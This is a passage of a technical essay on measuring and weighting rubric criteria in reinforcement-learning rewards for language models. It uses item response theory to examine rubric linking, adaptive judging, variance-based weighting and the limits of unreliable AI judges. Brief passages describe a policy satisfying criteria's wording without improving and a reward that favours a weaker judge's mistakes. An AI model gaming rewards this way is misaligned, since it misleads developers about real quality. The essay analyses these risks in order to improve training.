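Once the rubric changes, a rise or fall in reward no longer shows whether the policy is getting better or worse. On the earlier rubric of ten criteria with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, a response of quality 1 gets an average reward of 0.82. If training raises quality to 2 and developers replace three of the criteria with ones of difficulty 3, the average reward falls to 0.72, although the responses are better.

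GRPO isn't affected, because every response in a group gets the same rubric. The problem is for people who use the reward to decide whether training is working or when to stop. *RuACT* warns that its reward curves can't be compared directly across scoring rules. The same caution applies to Shen and colleagues, whose reward rose by up to 160% during training while rewards under other rubrics rose by 10% to 20%. A harder rubric starts lower, so the same progress is a larger percentage. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 is a gain of 100%, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 is a gain of 12.5%.

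Exam boards face this problem whenever they write a new version of a test. They often include some of the same questions, called anchors, in both versions. In the example, the seven criteria that appear in both rubrics serve as anchors. Their pass rate rises from 82% to 95%, which corresponds to exactly one unit of quality under the two-parameter model. The anchors therefore show the improvement even though the three new criteria lower the reward.

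With real data, developers would fit an item response model to each version. Each fit sets its own zero and unit, so the two quality scales are related by $q_{\text{new}} = A\,q_{\text{old}} + B$. The difficulties of the anchors follow the same rule, which gives

$$A = \frac{\text{SD}(b_{\text{new}})}{\text{SD}(b_{\text{old}})}, \qquad B = \text{mean}(b_{\text{new}}) - A \times \text{mean}(b_{\text{old}})$$

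where $b$ stands for the anchors' difficulties in each fit. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old fit and −2, −1 and 0 in the new one. They look easier because the new fit places its zero at the average of a better set of responses. Then $A$ is 1 and $B$ is −1, so a quality of 1 on the new scale equals 2 on the old.

Saturated criteria make poor anchors. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses, as in the earlier example, the seven easy criteria have a pass rate of 94.0% at quality 3 and 94.8% at quality 4. With 1,000 responses from each checkpoint, this difference is only about two standard errors. A good set of anchors varies in difficulty and includes some criteria that the current policy often fails. A developer who replaces only saturated criteria, as Tian and colleagues do, automatically keeps the most useful anchors.

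Developers can also grade saved responses from both checkpoints with the new rubric, which compares the checkpoints directly, without any model of difficulty. Exam boards mostly lack this option because last year's pupils can't easily sit this year's test. Tian and colleagues did something close to this regrading when they scored the same fresh scripts with the old and new criteria. They also kept their twelve test measures fixed throughout. They use a looser safeguard for rubrics shared across prompts, rejecting any revision that shifts the average reward on the same scripts by more than 0.35, about a third of the scale.

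Scores on anchors can also overstate progress when the anchors serve as rewards, because a policy can learn to satisfy a criterion's wording without getting better. Criteria that never enter the reward are safer for tracking progress, just as an exam board would want anchor questions that pupils haven't practiced.

Linking also assumes that both rubrics measure the same quality. If developers replace a criterion about covering the requested elements with one about whether the plot makes sense, no formula can put the two on one scale, and developers have to decide how much each should count.

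## Choosing and weighting criteria by how much they reveal

Writing harder criteria takes a capable writer, and many of the criteria that models propose don't distinguish between responses. Most rubrics already mix easy and hard criteria, so an easier approach is to make better use of those. The judge can check only the criteria likely to be informative, or the reward can give them more weight. Exam designers have long done something similar with computerized tests that choose each question based on the answers so far.

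### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test needs a bank of questions. Its designers first estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from earlier examinees' answers. For a new examinee, the computer sets the ability estimate to average and presents the question with the most Fisher information at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and presents the most informative remaining question at the new level, until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

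Suppose the bank has questions at every half unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the prior for ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first question has difficulty 0. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.49, so the next question has difficulty 0.5. Another correct answer raises it to 0.87, and the third question has difficulty 1. If the examinee gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to 0.60. The three answers have reduced the standard error from 1 to 0.63.

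Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, gave adaptive tests to language models during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then tested between 61 and 94 saved checkpoints from each of six other models. In a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very hard at the end, so no fixed selection of questions would have suited the whole run.

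With ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive scores rose much more steadily during training than scores from ten questions selected by an earlier method. The rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its score was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for the earlier method, and the total up-and-down movement between checkpoints was 62% smaller. Hofmann and colleagues also found that estimating ability with item response theory made the scores better at predicting results on other benchmarks of the same skill, while choosing questions adaptively made the scores steadier.

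Rubrics are a harder case than benchmarks, which can have thousands of questions that many models have already answered. A rubric often has about ten criteria, all written for one prompt, and nobody knows how difficult they are when training starts.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues get around this by predicting each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text. An embedding model turns the prompt and the criterion into lists of numbers, and two small networks convert these into the two parameters. The networks first learn from verdicts on saved responses to the training prompts.

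At each training step, the policy writes eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and the judge gives its verdicts. The method first holds the criteria's parameters fixed and finds the quality that best explains each response's verdicts, given a standard normal prior. GRPO uses this quality as the response's reward. The method then holds the qualities fixed and adjusts the two networks slightly so that their predictions fit the verdicts better. Statisticians call this alternating procedure expectation maximization.

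The predictions are rough. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between a criterion's predicted difficulty and its observed failure rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.48. Updating the networks during training slightly raised the average correlation between predicted pass rates and those at the next training step, from 0.58 to 0.60.

The reward depends on which criteria a response meets, so two responses that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards. Under the logistic curve, this happens only if the criteria differ in discrimination. Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve, where difficulty also matters because more surprising verdicts count for more.

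The earlier rubric has seven criteria of difficulty 0 and three of difficulty 3. If we instead use the normal curve and a discrimination of 1, a response that misses only one hard criterion has an inferred quality of 2.3, while a response that misses only one easy criterion has an inferred quality of 2.1, even though both meet nine of the ten criteria.

This order is reasonable if the judge is accurate, since good responses rarely miss easy criteria. But if the judge wrongly fails even 1% of the criteria that a response meets, about half of the misses it records on easy criteria at this level are errors, which the method counts as strong evidence.

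### The best possible weights

No score computed from the verdicts can be more precise than the Fisher information allows, and Yazdani and colleagues also work out which weights would let a rubric's total score reach that limit. Under the logistic curve, each criterion's weight should be proportional to its discrimination. Under the normal curve, the best weight for criterion $j$ at quality $q$ is proportional to

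$$\frac{a_j\,\phi(u_j)}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j = a_j(q - b_j)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $P_j$ is the chance of a pass. This weight changes with quality. As soon as two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is best at every level.

An easy criterion can deserve more weight than a hard one even when it provides much less information. If both have discrimination 1 and responses have quality 3, a criterion of difficulty 0 should get about twice the weight of a criterion of difficulty 3. But it provides only about 1/44 of the information, because almost every response meets it, so the extra weight rarely makes a difference. A criterion's information is therefore useful for deciding whether the judge should check it, but is a poor guide to its weight in the reward.

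The method's benefits in training varied by policy. Averaged over the four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than when trained with ordinary GRPO on fixed points. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Yazdani and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the true average gain could be small.

The gains with Qwen3.5-4B appeared where a more precise reward should help. Yazdani and colleagues sorted the medical and science criteria into eight bands by how often the untrained policy failed them. The new reward led by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the bands, including all the harder ones. The median response was also shorter than under ordinary GRPO on every dataset and with every policy, so the policies weren't meeting more criteria just by writing more.

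### Judging part of the rubric

The same model can be used to choose which criteria to judge. The method adds up each unjudged criterion's information over all eight responses, at their current quality estimates, and has the judge check the criterion with the highest total. It then updates the estimates and repeats the process. All eight responses are judged on the same criteria, so none is held to a harder standard than another.

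Yazdani and colleagues measured what share of the criteria could go unjudged while the resulting advantages kept an average correlation of 0.95 with those from the full rubric. On responses from trained policies, the share was 21.0% with adaptive selection, 19.3% with a simpler version that ranks the criteria once by their information at average quality, 13.0% with selection by discrimination alone, and 10.0% with random selection. On responses from untrained policies, the simpler version did slightly better than the adaptive one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing how difficult the criteria are, and little from updating the choice after each verdict.

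They also trained Qwen3.5-4B with partial judging. The scores below are the average share of available rubric points that the trained policy earned on test prompts. Here the text-based parameters stayed fixed during training:

| Reward | Criteria judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | All | 73.8 |
| Fixed points | Random half | 71.4 |
| Inferred quality | All | 75.2 |
| Inferred quality | 80%, chosen adaptively | 74.9 |
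| Inferred quality | Half, chosen adaptively | 73.9 |
| Inferred quality | Random half | 73.2 |

With half the criteria, adaptive selection matched ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. It cut the number of judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29% on the medical and science datasets. But at half the budget, the new scoring method added 1.8 points with random selection, and adaptive selection added only another 0.7. Judging half the rubric also made the reward less precise and lost nearly all of the method's advantage over fixed points.

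Skipping criteria that the policy usually meets carries the same risk as replacing them, because a policy that stopped warning about bleeding, for example, might lose no reward for some time. Developers can avoid this by having the judge check a few essential criteria every time, even when the verdicts are predictable.

### Weights based on pass rates

Simpler methods use only each criterion's pass rate in the current group, without an item response model. If a share $p$ of the responses meets a criterion, its verdicts have variance $p(1-p)$. In the one-parameter model, where every discrimination is 1, the information formula $a^2P(1-P)$ reduces to $P(1-P)$. When all the responses have about the same quality, $p$ estimates $P$, so the variance of the verdicts estimates the criterion's information.

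Choosing or weighting criteria by the variance of their verdicts doesn't work if some criteria distinguish better responses from worse ones more reliably than others. Suppose a criterion is so vague that the judge's verdicts are effectively random. About half the responses pass, which gives the highest possible variance, but the verdicts contain no information about quality.

DIVA, one of the methods Yazdani and colleagues used for comparison, weights each criterion by its variance plus a tiny constant. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious method, POW3R, which multiplies each human-assigned weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor rises when a criterion's verdicts have a larger standard deviation than those of other criteria in the same category (such as accuracy or completeness). Each category keeps the same total weight.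 The factors start at 1 and change only after each full pass through the training prompts.

Tyagi and colleagues first checked how much of a rubric fails to distinguish between responses. On 1,300 prompts, untrained policies met 17% to 26% of the criteria in every response and failed 20% to 33% in every response. With fixed weights, 45% to 51% of the weight within each category went to these criteria. The share was about as high among the most important criteria as among the rest.

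POW3R reduced this wasted weight by 8 to 12 points and widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25% to 37%. The wider spread does not necessarily improve training. When all eight responses meet a criterion, moving its weight proportionally to the other criteria multiplies every remaining difference by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. POW3R can still improve training by changing the balance among criteria that separate the responses, or between categories.

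In the item response model, however, weighting by variance usually makes the total score less precise. A criterion that nearly every response meets already contributes little to the differences in reward, so lowering its weight discounts it a second time. The earlier rubric has seven criteria of difficulty 0 and three of difficulty 3, with the logistic curve and discriminations of 1.5. At quality 2, equal weights capture all of the rubric's information, 1.72, while weighting by standard deviation captures 1.60 and weighting by variance captures 1.39. POW3R loses less information because it limits its factors.

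The results from Yazdani and colleagues' main comparison on Qwen3.5-4B fit this ordering only partly:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Fixed points | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| Inferred quality, parameters from text | 75.2 |
| Inferred quality, parameters from text and updated | 75.5 |

DIVA did worse than fixed points, as the theory suggests, but POW3R did better. Part of POW3R's gain may come from giving every category equal weight. Tyagi and colleagues tested this change separately on two datasets with three policies each, averaging each result over three training runs. Equal category weights raised the score over fixed points by 0.8 to 1.7 points, and the changing factors added another 0.8 to 2.2.

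POW3R's results on speed are harder to explain. On a set of questions about images, the POW3R policy passed a validation score of 46% at step 83, while the policy with equal categories needed 332 steps. But the published settings allow at most 32 prompts per step, so one pass through the 8,000 training prompts takes at least 250 steps. During that first pass, all the factors are 1 and the two rewards are identical, so the early lead must have another cause, perhaps chance or a difference in setup.

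### Weights based on room for improvement

Variance is the same for a criterion that 10% of responses meet as for one that 90% meet. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, argue that the harder criterion should get more weight because the policy has more left to learn there. Their judge scores each criterion on a scale. They average each criterion's scores within the group, counting the better responses more, and convert the result to a share $P$ of the maximum. They multiply the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$, which is 81 times as large when $P$ is 10% as when it is 90%.

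They trained three policies with 7 to 30 billion parameters, starting from criterion weights that GPT-4o had assigned. Their method beat the best fixed weighting on all six benchmarks with every policy, by 1.3 to 2.5 points on average. The benchmarks include science, writing and general instructions. Three of the six don't grade by rubric, and the gains on those are more convincing.

This is compatible with the theory of optimal weights because the theory assumes that all the criteria measure one quality. If an answer can be fluent but incomplete, the most precise measure of its overall quality may not be the most useful reward for training. A policy that is already fluent benefits more from a reward that emphasizes completeness.

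*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also moves weight toward requirements that the policy often fails, but it protects the rubric's priorities. It sorts criteria into groups by importance and raises a group's weight when its failure rate is above average. It limits these adjustments so that nice-to-have criteria can't outweigh essential ones of the same type. The full method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO. The method also rewrites criteria and makes the judge look for supporting evidence, so the weighting may account for little of the improvement.

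Fan and Yoon point out that no weight can fix a loosely worded criterion. If a criterion says that the response "considers the patient's location" when it should require the response to ask where the patient lives, a response that only mentions regional differences still earns the credit. Raising the weight increases this undeserved credit.

### Capitalization on chance

Choosing criteria by their estimated information tends to favor those whose discrimination is overestimated by chance, even when every criterion is well written. Exam researchers call this problem capitalization on chance.

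Suppose 100 criteria all have a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.3. The ten highest estimates will average about 1.5. Since information grows with the square of discrimination, these ten criteria will seem to provide about 2.3 times as much information as they do, and the standard error calculated from that information will be about a third too small. If the ten were chosen from only 20 criteria, their estimates would be less extreme, and they would seem to provide about 1.6 times as much information as they do.

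Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe the general problem as selecting the best subset of a set of random variables. They had studied it in 2000 by simulating adaptive tests with question banks calibrated on samples of different sizes. According to Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, the tests selected questions more often when their parameters came from small samples, especially samples of 250 people, and were therefore the least certain. Under some conditions, choosing 20 questions from a bank of 1,200 gave less accurate estimates of ability than choosing from a smaller bank.

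Olea and colleagues ran simulations with banks of 197 and 788 questions, based on a real English grammar test. Over wide ranges of ability, the adaptive tests overstated their precision by up to 40%. The problem was worst with small calibration samples and large banks. The ability estimates were much less affected.

GRPO never uses the standard errors, but overstated precision still matters for rubrics when a method turns estimated usefulness into a weight, because the error then enters the reward directly. The samples are also small, often only eight responses per group. Yazdani and colleagues compared pass rates from separate sets of eight responses to the same prompt. For criteria whose true pass rates seemed to be between 10% and 90%, the majority verdict differed between sets 26% to 32% of the time.

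Near the ceiling, the judge's mistakes can make a criterion seem to separate responses when it doesn't. Suppose all eight responses meet a criterion and the judge wrongly fails 1% of them. The chance that it fails at least one, creating a false split, is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. A rubric with 20 such criteria will have about 1.5 false splits per group on average. If only one other criterion truly separates the responses, most of the criteria that seem informative reflect only the judge's mistakes. An error rate of 1% is realistic. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on the same response and criterion, 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority.

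Variance weighting can greatly increase the effect of such a mistake. Suppose all eight responses meet all ten criteria, but the judge wrongly marks one response as failing one criterion. An equally weighted rubric gives that response 0.9 and the others 1. Under DIVA, the nine unanimous criteria have almost no weight, so the response's reward drops to nearly zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make the advantages the same in both cases. Some developers remove that division to avoid magnifying small errors. Without it, the response's advantage is −0.09 with equal weights and almost −0.88 under DIVA.

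Yazdani and colleagues tested the methods by adding artificial errors to 30% of the criteria and comparing the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts, on a scale where 100 means the same direction. At the middle of three error levels, the averages over the four datasets were 30 for DIVA, 36 for POW3R, 41 for simply counting the criteria met, and 46 for inferred quality. DIVA and POW3R scored lowest because random errors raise a criterion's variance, which tends to make both methods give it more weight. The errors also weaken the criterion's agreement with the others, so a fitted item response model gives it a lower discrimination.

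When the mistakes were spread evenly over all criteria, or when the judge was lenient toward longer responses, the item response model did about a point worse than a count of the criteria met. These tests also fitted the model's parameters separately to each rubric's verdicts, whereas the trained policies used parameters predicted from text.

Predicting the parameters from text partly protects against capitalization on chance, because the networks learn from many prompts instead of one group. When Yazdani and colleagues replaced the text-based parameters with difficulties calculated from observed pass rates, the score fell from 75.2 to about 73.9, no better than with fixed points. They also set every discrimination to 1, so noisy pass rates may explain only part of the drop.

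Van der Linden and Glas recommend cross-validation, which uses separate data for choosing questions and for measuring with them. A developer could likewise choose criteria using earlier responses and score only new ones. The developer could also ask the judge again whenever a single response fails a criterion that all the others meet. If the judge's errors are independent, it would wrongly fail a response twice in a row once in 10,000 times, and the chance of a false split would drop from 7.7% to 0.08%. Asking again doesn't help if the judge misreads the same sentence both times.

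### The limit set by the hardest criterion

Selection works well when the bank contains questions at the right level. Suppose a bank has criteria at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the judge can check ten of them. The table gives the total information about a response of quality 3:

| Difficulties in the bank | Ten random criteria | Ten most informative criteria |
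|---|---|---|
| −2 to 4 | 2.04 | 5.37 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Good selection gives more than two and a half times as much information as random selection with the wider bank, but less than twice as much with the easier bank, where it leaves a standard error of 2.7. At this level, one criterion of difficulty 3 gives about as much information as 23 of difficulty 0, so checking all 21 criteria in the easier bank would still reveal less than checking a single well-placed hard one.

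Weighting criteria differently cannot separate two responses that both get full marks, because they stay tied under any rule that uses only the verdicts, including POW3R and any item response model. Grading each response on different criteria could give them different scores, but only because one set of criteria was harder.

Many real groups are close to this situation. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, 52% to 80% of criteria had the same verdict for all eight responses, depending on the dataset and policy. Inferred quality reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical questions, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on science questions. Most of the science pairs that stayed tied had probably received identical verdicts.

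A rubric can also contain the right hard criterion without helping, if no response in the group meets it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, note that reweighting scores cannot introduce behavior that the sampled responses lack. If none of eight warfarin answers mentions paracetamol's effect on the drug, a criterion about it doesn't change the advantages at any weight.

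Developers can use saved verdicts to check whether better selection or weighting is worth trying. If several criteria have pass rates between 10% and 90% among the current policy's responses, the rubric still detects differences that selection or weighting can use. If nearly every criterion has a pass rate above 98%, as the original eight would for both warfarin answers, most of the remaining differences in reward may be the judge's errors, and amplifying them would do more harm than good.

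## When the grader itself cannot tell which response is better

Better criteria help only if the judge applies them correctly. Suppose the ninth criterion in the warfarin rubric requires any advice about paracetamol to be medically accurate. A judge that lacks the relevant pharmacological knowledge will still return a verdict, perhaps based on how confident the answer sounds. The resulting differences in reward will have little to do with quality.

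### Hard criteria with an unreliable judge

The four-parameter model covers this case. Suppose the judge returns the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whether or not the response meets the criterion, so that $c = e$ and $d = 1 - e$. The information from a criterion at its own difficulty is then

$$I(b) = \frac{a^2}{4}\,(1 - 2e)^2$$

A judge that is right 95% of the time keeps 81% of the information. At 80% it keeps 36%, and at 60% only 4%. The table applies this to ten criteria with a discrimination of 1.5. The last three columns compare a response of quality 3 with one of quality 2:

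| Ten criteria | Information at quality 3 | Better one scores higher | Tie | Worse one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0, judge always right | 0.24 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| Difficulty 3, judge always right | 5.63 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| Difficulty 3, judge right 80% of the time | 2.03 | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Difficulty 3, judge right 60% of the time | 0.23 | 53% | 17% | 30% |

The first and last rows give almost the same information, but only the first produces mostly ties. The unreliable judge's rewards vary, even though its pass rate barely depends on quality. That pass rate rises from 44% at quality 2 to 56% at quality 4, compared with 18% to 82% for an accurate judge.

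Adding more hard criteria helps only slowly. A judge that is right 60% of the time needs 25 criteria to match a single criterion applied by an accurate judge, and that holds only if its errors are independent. If the judge lacks one fact about paracetamol, it will misjudge every criterion that depends on that fact.

Ratings have a similar limit. In the graded response model, a single rating can't give more information than $a^2/3$, where $a$ is the judge's discrimination, however many marks the scale has and wherever its thresholds lie. The limit is 3.0 for a judge with a discrimination of 3 and 0.33 for a judge with a discrimination of 1.

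### Responses better than the judge

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a judge model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counts as correct when the judge makes the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a right answer counts as wrong when the judge gets the question wrong.

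A small example shows what this could do to training. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and rewards answers that match its own. Until the policy reaches 80% accuracy, it is right only on questions the judge also gets right. After that, it also gets right some questions the judge gets wrong. When both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time, the average Kim and colleagues found across pairs of 71 models. A policy that is right 70% of the time then scores 82%. The score peaks at 92% when the policy matches the judge's accuracy, then falls to 86% for a policy that is right 90% of the time and 80% for one that is always right. Real models' knowledge doesn't overlap this neatly, but the pattern is worrying because the reward favors the judge's mistakes once the policy is more accurate than the judge.

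A judge that reads a full response could do better than this, since a good argument in the response might correct the judge's mistake. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one right and one wrong, so style does little to show which is right. A judge sees each pair in both orders and fails the pair if its two verdicts contradict each other.

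GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when it first had to write its own answer. Tan and colleagues compare the first figure with random guessing, which is slightly harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin for each order of the two responses would score 25%. They also had four models solve the same problems. Three were about as accurate at solving as at judging, with gaps of two points or less, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was seven points more accurate at judging. All four models were better at judging math solutions than at producing them, but worse at judging code than at writing it.

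Claude 3.5 Sonnet had particular difficulty judging its own responses. It scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's responses and 44.8% on a second set built from its own. The second set was somewhat harder for other judges too, but GPT-4o scored only about three points lower on it. This matters for training recipes in which the policy acts as its own judge, as in DeepSeek-V4.

Scores have since risen. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, reached 80.9%, and Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a listing of published results, listed several open models at 79% to 84% in January 2026. But a 2024 model wrote the response pairs. A policy trained today writes better responses with subtler mistakes, so a judge's score on the old pairs is weak evidence of how well it would grade that policy.

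Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how judges' accuracy changes as the responses improve. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, using three training methods for each. The training pairs came from weak models that solve 17% to 26% of such problems. They then tested the judges on the same new problems with solutions from weak models and with solutions from stronger models that solve 42% to 50%. For all nine combinations of judge and training method, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' pairs.

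Outdated training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same three models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points of accuracy before any training as judges. Stronger models' mistakes seem to be harder to spot. Training on the stronger models' responses instead recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points. This training requires knowing which solutions are correct, which is easy in math but difficult for medical advice.

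### Repeatable ratings that are still wrong

When there are no correct answers to compare against, developers often check whether a judge is consistent. Choi and colleagues did this with the graded response model. They made small changes to a judge's instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and fitted a separate discrimination parameter and set of thresholds for each version. Each response has one quality value, which is the same across all versions. Reliability is the share of variance in these values that doesn't come from uncertainty in estimating them, and 0.7 is the usual minimum.

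Reliability depended heavily on the criterion. Among seven judges rating the correctness of assistants' replies, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Some values were low because of the rating scale. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one for three qualities of dialogue, reliabilities rose from between 0.57 and 0.87 to between 0.90 and 0.95. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further. More detailed instructions made ratings less sensitive to wording but mostly left reliability unchanged.

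However, a judge can be reliable in this sense and still be wrong. The quality values come from the judge's own ratings, so a judge that makes the same mistake under every wording looks reliable. Judges of generated images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, yet on one set of edited images the quality values from their ratings sometimes levelled off or fell as human ratings rose.

Humans and language models also find different things hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open models on 1,600 news summaries. The study fitted an extended Rasch model to each group, allowing for strict and lenient raters, and called a rating task hard if the ratings still differed greatly from the Rasch model's predictions. Checking a summary's facts against the article was hard in 74.7% of cases for the language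 models and 50.8% for the humans, while judging coherence was hard in 34.8% of cases for the models and 57.3% for the humans. When the comparison included only expert raters and the larger models, the two groups' quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69, but there was almost no correlation between the cases each group found hard. A judge whose scores correlate well with human scores overall can therefore still be poor at assessing the factual criteria that separate two fluent answers.

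### Averaging several judges

If judges err independently, averaging them is an easy fix. Suppose each of $m$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right)$$

More judges shrink the second term but not the first. The average can therefore never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent judges. The table shows how often the average ranks two responses correctly if a single judge does so 69% of the time and the errors are normal:

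| Error correlation | 1 judge | 3 judges | 8 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 81% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| 0.65 | 69% | 72% | 73% | 73% |

The last row is close to what Kim and colleagues found when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of models with average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This is probably an overestimate, because any error in the human ratings used as the truth would appear in every model's error. But the models' errors were also correlated on multiple-choice questions, and more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. A panel of the best available judges may therefore be less diverse than the number of companies behind it suggests.

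Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem with rubric criteria. They compared three language-model judges with two classifiers that return only probabilities for the permitted verdicts, using 5,003 human-labeled cases that each paired one response with one criterion. On the errors that one classifier made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. The figure was 86.5% for the other classifier.

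Passing the classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with ideal cutoffs. This is a small gain given how differently the two kinds of judge work. Some of the errors the two judges share may come from mistakes in the labels. On the graded criteria, the human raters may also have followed conventions that the criteria don't state.

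Asking one judge several times is the extreme case, because its systematic errors repeat in every call and only its random errors average out.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) analyzed judges using item response theory, treating each judge as an examinee and each pair of responses as a question. Differences between judges accounted for 84.3% of the variance on JudgeBench and 96.4% on RewardBench 2, and differences in how difficult the pairs were accounted for most of the rest. Choosing a better judge should therefore matter more than choosing easier pairs. However, the judges' shares are this large partly because the panels mixed very weak judges with strong ones. The results also don't show that anyone can build a judge better than the best one in the panel.

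Li argues for keeping weak judges in a panel because their disagreements help show which verdicts are uncertain. That is plausible when the judges differ, but adding four small judges to the panel of 174 on RewardBench 2 made the combined predictions slightly worse, which Li attributes to redundancy. The paper's most striking result, a reported rise in JudgeBench accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9% after recalibrating the combined score, deserves little weight because it is hard to believe that rescaling one number could improve accuracy that much.

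### Raising the judge's competence

Some criteria don't need a language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reported a best overall score of 84.1% on a test where guessing usually gives 25%. On instructions such as answering without the letter u, the best grader scored only 66.3%, and Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, scored 41.9%. A few lines of code can check such an instruction perfectly, and Malik and colleagues used programs to label these responses. Automated tests, calculators and drug database lookups can do the same for other criteria.

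More reasoning helps a grader when the question has a definite answer. On JudgeBench, o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort. Rao and Callison-Burch saw no comparable benefit. Their main findings held at high effort and with each supplier's more expensive model, which tended to repeat the same errors. Most of their criteria rate qualities such as helpfulness or how natural a reply sounds, which may have no definite answer.

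Training a model as a grader can also help. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, while the general model of the same family and size scored 40.9% as a judge. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule. A reward model scores each response separately, so changing their order can't change which one it prefers, and it would get 50% by guessing.

Reference answers give the judge knowledge it lacks, and they added about eight points in the HealthBench experiment described at the start. But in *AgentJudgeBench*, a set of 3,808 tasks in which a model must call software tools in the right order, a reference sometimes made judges less accurate. Without one, judges of every size scored between 77% and 82% on the hard tasks. On open-ended questions, a judge that relies on a reference may also mark down a response that is better than the reference.

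### Checking one criterion at a time

A common reply is that a judge only has to check specific criteria, which should be easier than deciding which answer is better overall. This is persuasive for the warfarin question. A judge with no knowledge of pharmacology can verify that an answer says regular paracetamol strengthens warfarin's effect, because the person or model that wrote the criterion has already supplied that knowledge.

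The evidence supports giving a judge written criteria when they come from someone more capable than the judge. Wizwand's *Preference Prediction on RewardBench 2* lists April 2026 results for two 8-billion-parameter reward models that write out their reasoning. Rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the first model's score from 67.6% to 73.9% and the second's from 45.6% to 59.6%. When the small models wrote their own rubrics, the first gained 1.8 points and the second lost 4.8. In *AgentJudgeBench*, structured rubrics improved judges' scores by up to 6.5 points.

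*Magis-Bench* (2026) seems to offer stronger support, but its evidence is limited. Four leading models used official marking schemes to grade 23 models on Brazilian examinations for judges, and their rankings were almost identical. However, those rankings came from average scores over 74 questions, and graders can agree on averages much more easily than on which of two good answers to one question is better. The graders also gave nearly full marks to answers written with access to the marking schemes, but such answers ought to get full marks.

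In individual verdicts on HealthBench criteria, the language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed with the physicians' majority only 70% to 80% of the time. The judge in Yazdani and colleagues' experiments differed from its own majority verdict only about 1% of the time. The two studies used different judges and prompts, but the gap suggests that much of the error in verdicts is stable, so a developer wouldn't detect it by repeating the question.

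The wording of a criterion therefore matters a lot. A judge can easily check "recommends about 150 mEq", but has to work out the dose to check "recommends the correct dose". Splitting a judgment into parts helps if the parts contain the missing knowledge. Some qualities, such as whether an argument holds together, are hard to split because someone still has to follow the whole argument. If a policy is already stronger than any available rubric writer, nobody may be able to write a criterion that specific.

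### Telling the three ceilings apart

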